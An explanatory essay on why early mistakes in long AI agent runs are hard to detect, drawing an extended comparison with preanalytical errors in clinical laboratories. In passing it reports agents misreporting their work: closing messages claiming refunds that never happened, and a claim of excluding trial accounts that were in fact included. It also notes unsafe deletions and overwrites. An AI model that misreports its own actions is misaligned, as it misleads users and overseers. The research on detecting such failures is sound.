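# Detecting early errors in multi-step AI agent runs from later evidence

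## The problem: a sound-looking result built on a wrong early step

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly taking an action, such as running code or searching a folder, and reading the result. Businesses use agents to analyse data, repair software and answer customers, and one attempt at a task can take dozens or hundreds of steps. An error near the start can be hard to find afterwards, because all the work built on it may be competent. Clinical laboratories have faced a similar problem for decades. A blood specimen spoiled or mislabelled on the ward still gives a precise, believable number, so laboratories have had to work out which later evidence can expose the mistake.

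Suppose a sales manager asks an agent for the monthly sales trend over the financial year that has just ended. At step 1 the agent restates the request, and at step 2 it lists a folder holding two files, one for that year and one for the year before. At step 3 it loads the older file. This causes no error message, because both files have the same columns and cover twelve months. The agent removes duplicate orders and converts currencies in steps 4 to 9, adds up the months and fits a line in steps 10 to 15, and draws a chart with the months along the bottom in steps 16 to 19. At step 20 it reports that sales grew by about 2% a month, with a dip in August. Every figure is correct for the file the agent loaded, but that file covers the wrong year.

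The ordered record of all this is the run's trajectory. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each step of a trajectory into a thought, an action and an observation, which is whatever the environment returns. It counts a step as an error if the agent committed itself to something there, the choice was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and the choice led the task away from a solution. The earliest such step is the first mistake. Step 3 qualifies because the listing at step 2 had shown both files. If a colleague had saved the older data under the newer year's name, the chart would be just as wrong, but the agent would have made no mistake in loading that file.

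*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an error at step t of a failed run as decisive if replacing it with a correct action would make the run succeed. Everything before t stays the same, and the later steps can adjust. If several steps meet this test, the earliest is chosen. The definition doesn't specify how much the later steps may change. If they could all become correct, almost any early error would count as decisive, so it seems better to change only the steps that depended on the corrected one.

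In the sales run, step 3 is both the first mistake and the decisive error. Real runs are often less clear. Of the 2,518 runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 343 solved the task despite a marked mistake, and 588 failed without any single mistake that the annotators could identify. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and could confirm a decisive step in only 66, mostly because the agents had stopped before finishing.

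A root fault is a new error, such as loading the wrong file, and a cascade fault is a consequence of an earlier error. The agent would have committed a cascade fault if it had gone on to attribute a jump in March to a price rise that only took effect the following year. A silent failure is a failed run whose end shows no sign that anything went wrong. Rahman and colleagues measured this by checking whether the last step of a failed run was correct taken by itself, and it was in about 84% of failed software and computer-use runs. A last step can be correct without the final report being convincing, so a careful reader would not necessarily have been fooled in 84% of those runs.

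### Why the finished output is not enough

A reviewer who receives only the chart and the summary can check that the line matches the monthly totals, that there are twelve totals, and that the summary answers the manager's question in the form it was asked. The sales run passes all of these checks. The file name that would reveal the error appears at step 3 but not in the chart or the summary.

Errors of this kind are common in real data analysis by agents. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its own plans, scored zero. In 405 of them, the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. The most common silent error was choosing the wrong data or scope, as in the sales run. A case study in *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, is even closer to the sales run. The agent left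 out two required data sources when planning and then analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, which invalidated everything that followed.

The agent's own account of its work is not enough to show whether the result is sound either. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that says it excluded trial accounts when its query included them.

Reading the output does sometimes reveal the error, though. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system. A person reading the system's messages caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while the automated checks kept passing. The sales manager might also catch the error if she remembered a good August. But the failures in Wu's system lasted between 13 hours and 60 days before anyone noticed, and the study, written by the system's operator, necessarily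 omits any that nobody has noticed yet.

### Detecting, locating and explaining

"Finding the error" can mean any of three tasks. Detecting is recognizing that the run went wrong, here that the chart is not the one the manager asked for. Locating is naming the step where it went wrong, here step 3. Explaining is giving the cause, which the description of the sales run doesn't give. The agent may have misread "the year just ended", or taken the first file in the list without looking at its name, and each cause would need a different fix. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) ask much the same three questions about a trajectory in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, and observe that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50.

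A judge that can tell a run has failed may still fail to find the first mistake. When Rahman and colleagues used GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, to judge computer-use runs, it flagged 97.8% of the failed runs but named the exact first mistake in only 32.3%. Explaining the failure is a further problem. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) points out that one cannot tell from a wrong final answer whether the agent accepted the first thing it saw, checked it against more bad evidence, or obtained the right correction and then drew the wrong conclusion.

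Much of the research on agents concerns failure attribution, which means finding the step (and, where several agents work together, the agent) that caused a known failure. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error only for failed runs (Z = 1), and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) likewise starts from a failed trajectory. So does *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which calls the visible mismatch at the end of a run the final failure symptom. The symptom may appear far from the step that caused it. On a benchmark, an answer key reveals the mismatch. The sales manager has no answer key and sees no symptom, so she would not think to look for a faulty step.

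For this reason, Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, treats detection as an earlier and separate problem, and the results suggest it is difficult. In 616 of 1,730 failed customer-service runs, the agent's closing message claimed an action, such as a refund, that had not happened. Advani asked five language models, with five different prompts, to tell these runs from real successes. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

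### What happens to a blood sample

In a blood test, the machine that analyses the sample comes late in a chain of steps that starts with a doctor's decision and ends back with the doctor. Laboratory medicine calls this chain the total testing process, or the brain-to-brain loop. *Evaluating laboratory request forms submitted to haematology and blood transfusion departments* traces the second term to George Lundberg.

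A doctor chooses a test and fills in a request. A nurse or phlebotomist (someone trained to draw blood) identifies the patient, fills the tubes, mixes the blood with the additives inside them and labels them. A porter or pneumatic tube takes them to the laboratory, where staff register them and spin most of them in a centrifuge. These steps are part of the preanalytical phase. *The impact of laboratory staff training workshops on coagulation specimen rejection rates* quotes the international standard ISO 15189, which defines this phase as ending when the examination begins. In the analytical phase, an instrument measures the analyte, the substance or property of interest, such as potassium or haemoglobin. The postanalytical phase runs from the report to the doctor's interpretation and any action the doctor takes in response.

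A preanalytical error happens before the measurement. A specimen may sit too long in a warm van, or a tube labeled with one patient's name may hold another's blood, which laboratories call "wrong blood in tube". Most laboratory errors arise in this phase. Mrazek, Lippi and colleagues (2020), in *Errors within the total laboratory testing process*, attribute the low error rates inside the laboratory to strict control by trained staff. *Bringing the clinical laboratory into the strategy to advance diagnostic excellence* describes much looser monitoring before and after the laboratory stage.

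*When Numbers Lie* (Zoubi, 2025) describes a case much like the sales example. A 33-year-old woman came to an emergency department short of breath. The laboratory reported a haemoglobin of 5 grams per decilitre, where 12 to 16 is normal for a woman, and marked it as critical but raised no doubt about the specimen. Her pulse and blood pressure were normal and she had no sign of bleeding. The doctors, afraid of missing a haemorrhage, gave her two units of blood and examined her stomach with an endoscope, but found no source of bleeding. The next morning her haemoglobin was 14.1. The nurse who had taken the first sample then reported drawing it from an intravenous line, where fluid can dilute the blood. Zoubi considers the doctors' decisions reasonable given what they knew, which seems fair because each decision followed sensibly from the reported value.

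Laboratory errors can also be easy to detect but hard to explain. *Case report of spuriously low sodium and calcium in a 36-year-old male* describes results that looked critically abnormal because staff had been late in separating the serum from the blood cells. Burst red cells and a misleading collection time on the request form obscured this cause.

### How far the comparison holds

The sales run and the haemoglobin result both come at the end of a long chain, with many tools handling the data in the first and many people handling the specimen in the second. Both end in a number that doesn't show what happened at the start. Checks that work on specimens might therefore work on agent runs too. But no published study appears to have tried laboratory checks directly on agents, so for now this is only a proposal, and there are reasons for caution.

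A laboratory measures potassium the same way thousands of times. *Use of external quality assessment in extra-analytical phases in clinical laboratories* notes that accreditation under ISO 15189 requires quality indicators across the whole testing process, which makes sense only because the steps stay the same. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so an error rate for "step 3" means little if step 3 changes between runs. The same request can also lead to different and equally acceptable answers, as Huo and colleagues stress, so a tester often has no fixed output to compare against. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents on converting neuroscience data and found that most errors varied from one run of a task to the next.

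A patient's earlier results can also suggest an error. The woman in Zoubi's report had a haemoglobin of 11.2 a month earlier, and a fall to 5 is suspicious in someone who looks well. A delta check automates this comparison by flagging any result that differs from the same patient's previous one by more than a set limit. Many agent tasks have no previous result, and even when one exists, it may not help. If the sales manager still had last year's report, the new chart would match it exactly, so a delta check would not flag it.

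In one respect, early errors are easier to trace in an agent run than in a blood test. Nobody can replay a blood draw, so Zoubi proposes that staff start recording where and how they take each specimen. An agent's trajectory can record every step, including the wrong file name, so anyone with a reason to look can find it.

### Scoring a check

A check can miss a real error or flag a sound run, so describing its accuracy takes more than one number. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of real errors that the check flags. Specificity is the share of sound cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged cases that are real errors, and is the measure that matters to whoever has to review the flagged runs.

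*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) offers real rates to work with. It concerns tools that return a well-formed answer with a wrong number in it, for instance because the tool ignored a misnamed filter. The researchers gave a language model the results of a consistency check, a test of whether pieces of evidence that should agree do agree, and had it judge the runs. It flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of the clean ones, so its sensitivity was 82.4% and its specificity 86.1%. Suppose it met 1,000 runs, 100 of them faulty. In round numbers:

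| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| Sound runs | 125 | 775 | 900 |
| Total | 207 | 793 | 1,000 |

Of the 207 flagged runs, 82 are faulty, a positive predictive value of about 40%. If errors were rarer, with only 10 of the 1,000 runs faulty, the same judge would flag about 8 faulty runs and 138 sound ones, and a reviewer would have to open about 18 flagged runs to find each real error. Naagarajan and Streif found that their detector's precision stayed low when failures were rare, and they advise using it to decide which runs a person should review first.

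Readers therefore need to consider published precision figures alongside the share of failed runs in the test set. On software tasks in the study by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-5.5 caught 82.0% of the failed runs with a precision of 60.9%. About half of all the runs had failed, so these figures imply that it also flagged more than half of the sound ones. At those rates, if only one run in ten had failed, about one flag in seven would have been right.

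## Where errors begin in laboratories and in agent runs

Much of what laboratories believe about where their errors begin comes from two studies at the university hospital in Padua, Italy. Both used the same design to study the "stat" laboratory, which handles urgent tests. For three months, doctors and nurses in four departments (internal medicine, nephrology, surgery and intensive care) recorded test results that seemed wrong, along with the patient's clinical details. A laboratory physician visited the departments every day and investigated each suspect result.

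Plebani and Carraro (1997), in *Mistakes in a stat laboratory*, counted 189 mistakes in 40,490 analyses (0.47%). Of these, 68.2% occurred before analysis, 13.3% during it and 18.5% after it. About three-quarters had no effect on the patient's outcome, but 37 patients had unnecessary further investigations, and 12 received inappropriate care or an inappropriate change of treatment.

*Errors in a Stat Laboratory* (Plebani, 2007) reports a repeat of the first study by the same two researchers ten years later. Clinicians questioned 393 of 51,746 results, and the laboratory confirmed 160 of them as errors, a rate of 0.31%. Of these errors, 61.9% were preanalytical, 15% analytical and 23.1% postanalytical. *A study of error rates in laboratory medicine* (2007), a summary for hospital staff, lists fourteen causes of the preanalytical errors, most often badly filled tubes and misidentified patients.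 Infusion fluid in the specimen, which probably caused the false haemoglobin of 5 in Zoubi's case, fell from 20.6% to 1.9%. These appear to be shares of all errors, which would mean a drop from about 39 cases to 3. Mrazek and colleagues attribute the drop to corrective action.

With numbers this small, one incident can change the percentages substantially. James Westgard's *Errors before the Laboratory* (2007) points out that all 37 postanalytical errors in the second study came from a single problem with the laboratory's computer system. Without them, the preanalytical share would have been about 80% instead of 62%.

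### Why the preanalytical share varies

Later studies have found a higher share of preanalytical errors. Van Moll, Egberts and colleagues analysed 327 incident reports that staff at a hospital in Utrecht had filed voluntarily (*The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors in the Clinical Laboratory Testing Process*, 2023). Lin combined technologists' interventions, incident reports and automated records from a large US laboratory (*Pre-analytical phase errors constitute the vast majority of errors in clinical laboratory testing*, 2025).

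| Study and years of data | How errors came to light | Errors | Preanalytical | Analytical | Postanalytical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plebani and Carraro, 1996 | Clinicians' suspicions | 189 | 68.2% | 13.3% | 18.5% |
| Plebani, 2006 | Clinicians' suspicions | 160 | 61.9% | 15.0% | 23.1% |
| Van Moll and colleagues, 2017–18 | Voluntary reports | 327 | 77.1% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Lin, 2022–23 | Three combined sources | 87,317 | 98.4% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
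| The same, without haemolysis | Three combined sources | 26,569 | 94.6% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

Haemolysis, the bursting of red blood cells, made up 69.6% of the errors in Lin's count. Modern instruments can measure it automatically, so it can be detected without anyone questioning a result. But the preanalytical share is still 94.6% without haemolysis, so there must be other reasons for the difference. One is probably that technologists stop many bad specimens before anyone measures them. Those specimens enter the laboratory's records, but a doctor in Padua would never have seen a result to question.

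Westgard similarly says that if laboratory staff notice a tube that doesn't match its test order, a study based on laboratory records will probably include the error, but the Padua studies may not. An instrument that has drifted out of control would count in the Padua studies only if a clinician noticed a wrong result. Westgard also describes a Texas laboratory whose quality records for six months contained 196 errors, none of them analytical. He doubts that every test could have stayed in control that long, and suggests that the laboratory's controls may have been too weak to catch the ones that didn't.

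*Errors in laboratory medicine* (2002), a review by Plebani and colleagues, found the same pattern across the literature. Researchers who examined the testing process carefully found substantially more errors than those who relied on complaints or reports of near accidents. The researchers also had no shared definition of a laboratory error. Even so, the analytical phase accounted for only 13% to 32% of errors in the studies reviewed. It seems safe to conclude that most known errors happen outside the analysis, but not that any particular percentage applies to another hospital. In *Another look at Italian Laboratory Error Rates, 2014*, Sten Westgard complains that laboratories all over the world assumed that the first Padua results applied to them and began to treat analytical errors as negligible.

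Analytical errors still matter for patients. James Westgard reports that 24 of the 46 errors that led to inappropriate care in the second Padua study were analytical. If so, every analytical error in the study led to inappropriate care. In Utrecht, about 4% of preanalytical errors had major or disastrous consequences, compared with 18% of analytical and 27% of postanalytical errors. Van Moll and colleagues explain that a preanalytical error often stops or delays the test, while later errors take longer to notice. Of the 252 preanalytical errors in their study, 53 involved a specimen that staff had lost, never collected or never sent. Such errors cause delays and repeat blood draws, but they can't produce a plausible wrong result.

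### The errors nobody suspected

The Padua design has a serious gap. It counted a mistake only if a clinician thought the result looked wrong, so it could miss errors that produced believable results. A haemoglobin of 5 in a woman with a normal pulse would have qualified. But if a little infusion fluid had lowered her result from 14.1 to 12.5, which is still normal, nobody would have had a reason to record it. The same is true of a mislabelled tube if the other patient's values were unremarkable.

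In the second study, 160 of the 393 suspicions proved correct, so the clinicians' positive predictive value was about 41%. Their sensitivity is unknown, because nobody investigated the other 51,353 results. The rate of 0.31% is therefore a minimum. The shares by phase may also be inaccurate, because the design may have missed more analytical errors than preanalytical ones. A small calibration fault, for example, can shift many results slightly without making any one of them look strange. We can't tell from the published counts whether this happened.

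Counts that depend on people reporting errors can also be too low. Plebani (2009), in *The detection and prevention of errors in laboratory medicine*, observes that doctors seldom think of laboratory errors as a source of harm, and that laboratory professionals are reluctant to disclose their own errors for fear of blame. Van Moll and colleagues accept that staff in Utrecht underreported incidents. In Padua, the researchers asked clinicians to pay close attention for three months, which should have made them more likely to consider laboratory errors, but attention does little to reveal a wrong result that looks normal.

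### How Rahman and colleagues looked for mistakes

Researchers who study agents can avoid part of this gap. They can use a benchmark's answer key or tests to identify failed runs, however convincing the endings, and annotators can read whole trajectories, including those of successful runs. Rahman and colleagues did this for 2,518 runs. In 1,851 of them, which they classed as computer use, agents carried out tasks in a computer terminal, averaging 33 steps per run. Agents repaired real software in another 565 runs, averaging 28 steps, and analysed biological data in the remaining 102, averaging 10. The longest run had 200 steps. Many of the agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer agents may make a different mix of mistakes.

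Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. A third settled disagreements, and the researchers discarded the few runs that remained in dispute. The annotators judged only the agent's thoughts and actions, based on the information available to it at the time, and didn't count merely reading something as an error.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step the mistake was in. This is good agreement for such a difficult judgement, but the annotation screen may have raised it. For the science runs, the screen showed the correct answer and suggestions from AI judges, along with an instruction to check every step independently. Knowing the answer makes hindsight bias harder to avoid, and two people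 who see the same suggestion may choose the same step because of it.

The researchers then used AI judges to classify 6,967 mistakes from the software and computer-use runs, which had a label for every step. They had drawn up 88 categories in ten families beforehand. Gemini 3.1 Pro read each run, with the wrong steps already marked, and assigned every mistake to a category. It also decided whether each mistake was a root fault or a cascade fault, and named the earlier step responsible for each cascade fault.

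A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did the same work. The two models agreed fairly well on the family (kappa 0.66) and on root versus cascade (0.64), but poorly on the exact category (0.30), so Rahman and colleagues draw no conclusions from single categories. Both models come from Google and may make some of the same mistakes, so their agreement may overstate their accuracy.

### Root faults and their consequences

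Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that a program is installed. The terminal rejects its first command, so it tries again with different options, and then a third time. Anyone skimming the log will notice the three failed commands before the false assumption that caused them.

Rahman and colleagues found that action errors, such as invalid commands, wrong options and pointless repetitions, were the most common family but were mostly cascade faults. Most mistakes in three other families were root faults: reasoning errors, such as false assumptions and wrong diagnoses; tool and environment errors, such as missing installations and wrong folders; and memory errors, such as forgetting an earlier finding or goal. The last column below is the number of mistakes multiplied by the root share.

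| Family | Mistakes | Share of all mistakes | Root faults within the family | Approximate number of root faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 3,144 | 45.1% | 35% | 1,100 |
| Planning | 1,674 | 24.0% | 46% | 770 |
| Reasoning | 749 | 10.8% | 69% | 520 |
| Tool and environment | 479 | 6.9% | 75% | 360 |
| Memory | 86 | 1.2% | 74% | 60 |

As the researchers conclude, most action errors are symptoms. But action errors are so common that they still include the largest number of root faults, about twice as many as reasoning errors. A high share of memory errors are root faults, but memory errors are rare.

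The first mistakes support the researchers' view more clearly. In the 1,122 runs that had one, reasoning and planning errors accounted for 46% of first mistakes, compared with 35% of all mistakes. Action errors came first less often than their 45% share of all mistakes would suggest, but they were still the first mistake in 24% of these runs.

The first mistake in a run can come late. In the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues selected for their benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 7 in computer-use runs, which had a median length of 24 steps, and at step 14 in software runs, which had a median length of 23. Root faults also continue to appear after the first mistake, though their share of all mistakes falls from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third as errors spread.

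Tool and environment errors are the closest equivalent to preanalytical errors, because they often involve preparations that the main work depends on. They made up 14% of mistakes in the first third of a run and about 3% in the last third.

### Failed runs with no first mistake

Of the 1,367 failed runs, 588 (about 43%) had no identifiable first mistake. Rahman and colleagues call these diffuse failures and describe them as building up through several weak decisions, none of which is clearly wrong. Diffuse failures made up 50% of failures in software engineering, 43% in computer use and 28% in science.

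This may well be right for many of them. But the labels show only that the annotators didn't find a wrong step, and some of these runs may contain a mistake plausible enough to get past two careful readers. The study's safety audit suggests this can happen. It identified 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting data or overwriting files, and the annotators had labeled 54% of those steps correct. An unsafe action isn't necessarily wrong for the task, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, reading the whole record seems to leave fewer errors unsuspected but not to catch them all.

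Other researchers assign an origin to every failure. *ReCast* (2026) describes 1,496 failed runs for which three AI judges each named a root-cause step. All the valid answers agreed in 766 runs, and two of the three judges agreed in another 346. People reviewed the remaining 384 and chose a step for each. The judges' disagreement in these runs, about a quarter of the total, suggests that some had no obvious root cause. The measured share of diffuse failures probably depends a good deal on whether annotators may answer "none".

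### A second classification of agent failures

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) analysed 170 failed runs from customer service, cloud-computing incidents, web research and other tasks. They marked every failure in a run, then chose the critical one, defined as the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover. This isn't always the first mistake. In one run from the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the original annotators had blamed a step from which the agents recovered by switching from a web browser to a file reader. Barke and colleagues instead chose a later step, where an agent invented a file path.

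They sorted the critical failures into nine categories. Three annotators who independently classified 30 of the runs reached an average kappa of 0.89. Invalid tool calls, such as those missing an argument, were the critical failure in only one of the 170 runs. Misreading a tool's output was far more common, accounting for 20.5% to 34.1% of critical failures across the four groups of runs. Failure to follow instructions or an agreed plan accounted for 18.2% to 33.3%. These results support Rahman and colleagues' finding that the most obvious errors in a log are often not the ones that make the run fail.

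The two studies seem to disagree about misreading, however. Rahman and colleagues place only 1.5% of mistakes in their perception family, which covers misread and overlooked output. Part of the difference comes from the categories, since Rahman and colleagues put wrong inferences and misdiagnosed bugs under reasoning, and Barke and colleagues would count some of these as misread output. The tasks also differ, and Barke and colleagues count one failure per run instead of every mistake. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses another scheme, which groups failures into reasoning, control flow and action according to where they show up in the run. As with the laboratory figures, percentages from different studies can't be compared directly.

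Barke and colleagues also describe a case in which their automatic diagnostic system misidentified the cause of a failure. An agent coordinating several others acted as if it had downloaded a PDF when it hadn't, and based its plan on the missing file. Much later, at step 51, a content filter blocked the run, and the agent gave an unsupported final answer. The system identified the block as the cause. The block was real and easy to see, but the run had gone wrong earlier, when the agent treated the PDF as downloaded.

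### What the two fields have in common

In both fields, a fault often becomes visible at a later step than the one where it began. A false potassium value first appears when the instrument measures the specimen, though the instrument may be working perfectly. A rejected command may be the first sign of an assumption the agent made several steps earlier. Some failures begin before the agent does anything. Missing information from the user was the critical problem in a third of the failed customer-service runs that Barke and colleagues studied. Similarly, 29 of the 327 incidents in Utrecht began with a doctor's wrong order.

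However, laboratories and agent runs differ in what happens after the first error. An instrument that correctly measures a spoiled specimen adds no error of its own, but an agent working from a false belief often makes further mistakes, which is why Rahman and colleagues needed the category of cascade faults. These extra mistakes may draw attention to the problem, but they also give investigators more wrong places to look.

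Laboratories can also predict where early errors are likely to occur. In Padua, ward doctors and nurses drew the blood, so the wards were the obvious place to tackle contamination with infusion fluid. An agent run has no fixed equivalent of the ward, and the same model usually makes both the first mistake and the ones it leads to.

The error rates also differ greatly. Errors appeared in 0.31% of results in the second Padua study, while 54% of runs in Rahman and colleagues' study failed, and about 9% of steps in the software and computer-use runs were wrong. Benchmark designers choose difficult tasks, so agents doing routine work should fail less often.

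## How later steps conceal an early error

Later steps can hide an early error by reasoning correctly from it (inheritance), offsetting it with a second error (cancellation), dropping the clue that would have exposed it (loss of detail), or changing that clue into something believable (rewriting). More than one of these can happen in a run.

### Inheritance

In the sales run, steps 4 to 19 contain no new mistakes, but they all use the wrong year from step 3. A reviewer who compares each of these steps with the one before will find that they agree. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which later steps reuse intermediate tables, partial code edits and stored hypotheses as if they were correct, so the output can be consistent and still wrong. As the work grows, agents also tend to patch problems locally instead of going back to check their assumptions.

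Laboratory instruments inherit errors in the same way, as the analyser probably did when it measured the diluted blood in Zoubi's case.

Some assistants save notes between exchanges, and an earlier error can persist in those notes. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced errors through models with this kind of memory. The errors lasted for several turns, mainly because the models had written them into memory, and some stayed there without appearing in the replies. Repairing the memory reduced the errors more than repairing the later exchanges did, and repairing both removed nearly all of them.

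An agent could stop an early error from carrying into later steps by noticing it, but this is uncommon unless something visibly breaks. Rahman and colleagues had AI judges read what each agent wrote after its first mistake. In 38.5% of runs, the agent never acknowledged the mistake. When it did, an error message had usually prompted it. The agent caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven.

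### Does one error cause the next?

Wrong steps tend to cluster. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The earlier errors may not have caused the later ones, however.

It may not be, because difficult tasks and weak models produce clusters of errors even when no error causes another. Suppose that 95% of runs are easy, with a 1% chance of error at every step, and 5% are hard, with a 50% chance. Suppose also that each step is independent of the one before. Among 10,000 pairs of neighbouring steps, we would expect:

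| | Pairs | First step wrong | Then second also wrong | First step correct | Then second wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy runs | 9,500 | 95 | 1 | 9,405 | 94 |
| Hard runs | 500 | 250 | 125 | 250 | 125 |
| All runs | 10,000 | 345 | 126 | 9,655 | 219 |

In an invented example, a step is wrong 2.3% of the time after a correct step (219 of 9,655) and 37% of the time after a wrong one (126 of 345). These figures are close to the real ones for software, even though no error in the example causes another.

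The labels may also exaggerate the clustering, because an annotator who has just marked one step as wrong may be more likely to mark the next. The AI judges classified many later mistakes as cascade faults, but they were interpreting logs, and nobody reran the tasks without the first error. Researchers have to insert errors deliberately to learn whether early errors cause later ones.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how earlier errors affect a model's later accuracy on a very simple task. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct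 if the model added the right number to the total it already had, even if that total was wrong.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long history itself reduces accuracy somewhat. Sinha and colleagues call the additional effect of the errors self-conditioning, and suggest it arises because models learn to predict text that fits what came before. Larger models were no less susceptible. Thinking models, which reason before they answer, didn't show the effect, so agents built on them may be less prone to it.

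The experiment also had no environment, only inserted histories, as *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out. A real agent's mistake changes files or databases as well as the transcript. If the next step is also wrong, the agent may have been influenced by reading its own mistake, or it may be working with a damaged file.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) used a setup closer to a real agent run. The agents answered questions using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Each model did the same task twice, once normally and once with a single wrong value in its first tool call. For example, an agent might ask for the weather in London, and the test program would change the city to Manchester before running the request. The agent would then receive Manchester's weather and continue the task. It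 could not reject the wrong city before the request ran, but it could notice that the result was odd and ask again.

Over 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% in normal runs to 74.5% in altered runs. The increase was 44.7 percentage points among pairs where the altered run made at least one call and the tools accepted every call. These pairs most resemble the sales run, but Gurram cautions that this figure is descriptive, not causal, because the pairs were selected by what happened in the altered run. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also had to guess the tools' parameter names, which helps explain why so many normal runs failed.

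Two experiments show that an early error can cause a wrong final answer and that, on a simple task, errors in the history can cause new errors in models that don't think first. Neither experiment shows how much of the clustering of errors in real runs is causal.

### Why the last step usually looks right

The last step was correct in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied. A figure in their paper gives 83.5% overall, with 70.7% for software and 87.6% for computer use.

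This figure mostly reflects the fact that even failed runs consist largely of correct steps, so it is weak evidence that agents cover up their errors. Only about 9% of all steps in these runs were wrong, so a step picked at random would be correct about 91% of the time. The last steps of failed runs were wrong somewhat more often than average. Checking only the last step is a poor test for much the same reason that checking any other single step would be.

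### Cancellation

When a later step inherits an error, its result is wrong in a way that someone might notice. A second error can hide the first by pushing the result back towards the expected value. Similarly, an error in a blood specimen can offset a real abnormality in the patient and make the test result look normal.

Potassium provides the clearest example. Its normal concentration in plasma, the liquid part of blood, is about 3.5 to 5.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and both low and high values can disturb the heart's rhythm. The tubes used for blood counts contain EDTA, an additive that prevents clotting by binding calcium, usually in the form of a potassium salt. If staff pour blood from such a tube into another, or touch the additive with a syringe tip and then fill the next tube, potassium goes with it. Lorde, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *Potassium ethylenediaminetetraacetic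 acid (kEDTA) sample cross-contamination*, give the amounts. Each molecule of the salt K2EDTA releases two potassium ions, and each molecule of K3EDTA releases three. If E is the concentration of EDTA in the specimen and n is 2 or 3, then:

measured potassium = true potassium + n × E

Take a patient whose true potassium is 2.9 mmol/L, which needs attention, and suppose that K2EDTA gets into the specimen:

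| EDTA (mmol/L) | Potassium added | Measured potassium | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.9 | Low |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.3 | Low |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.7 | Normal |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.9 | Normal |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.9 | High |

Contamination between 0.3 and 1.05 mmol/L would hide this patient's low potassium. With K3EDTA, the range would be 0.2 to 0.7 mmol/L. More contamination than that would make the result abnormal again, and so easier to question.

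This seems to have happened to an 84-year-old woman described in *A case of hyperkalaemia associated with hypocalcaemia*. She was lethargic and had lost her appetite, and her first blood test showed moderately high potassium and severely low calcium. But she had none of the usual symptoms of low calcium, and her electrocardiogram showed no sign of either problem. A repeat test found normal calcium and low potassium. EDTA in the first sample had raised the potassium reading from below the normal range to above it. With less EDTA, the potassium reading could have been normal, and her doctors would have had less reason to repeat the test.

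*Pseudonormokalemia case report* (Šálek and Stejskal, 2024) describes a low potassium that passed for normal, though the cause was different. A 50-year-old man with sepsis had a potassium of 4.0 mmol/L in serum, the liquid that remains after blood clots. He also had an unusually high count of platelets, cell fragments that help blood to clot and release potassium in the process. The laboratory routinely recommended a second measurement, in unclotted blood, for any patient with such a count, even if the first result was normal. The second result was 2.9 mmol/L. Staff drew that specimen almost four hours later, so his potassium may have changed a little, but the two kinds of specimen normally differ by no more than 0.3 mmol/L.

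Šálek and Stejskal also cite Delgado and colleagues' study of potassium results that platelets may have distorted. In 85% of the affected cases, the reading was normal rather than high. If that is typical, clinicians who question only abnormal results would miss most errors of this kind. Burst red cells can have the same effect. *Is There a Risk of Misinterpretation of Potassium Concentration from Undetectable Hemolysis* examined emergency-department analysers that can't detect burst cells. Among samples with low potassium, burst cells raised the average reading into the normal range.

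Nobody seems to have counted how often EDTA hides a low potassium, and ordinary screening wouldn't reveal these cases. The laboratory in *EDTA sample contamination is common and often undetected* (2009) measured EDTA when a patient had an unexplained potassium above 6.0, which caught 9 of 31 contaminated samples. For a month, it also tested samples with low calcium, magnesium or zinc, and found the other 22. The original screening would have missed a potassium that EDTA had raised from 2.9 to 3.7.

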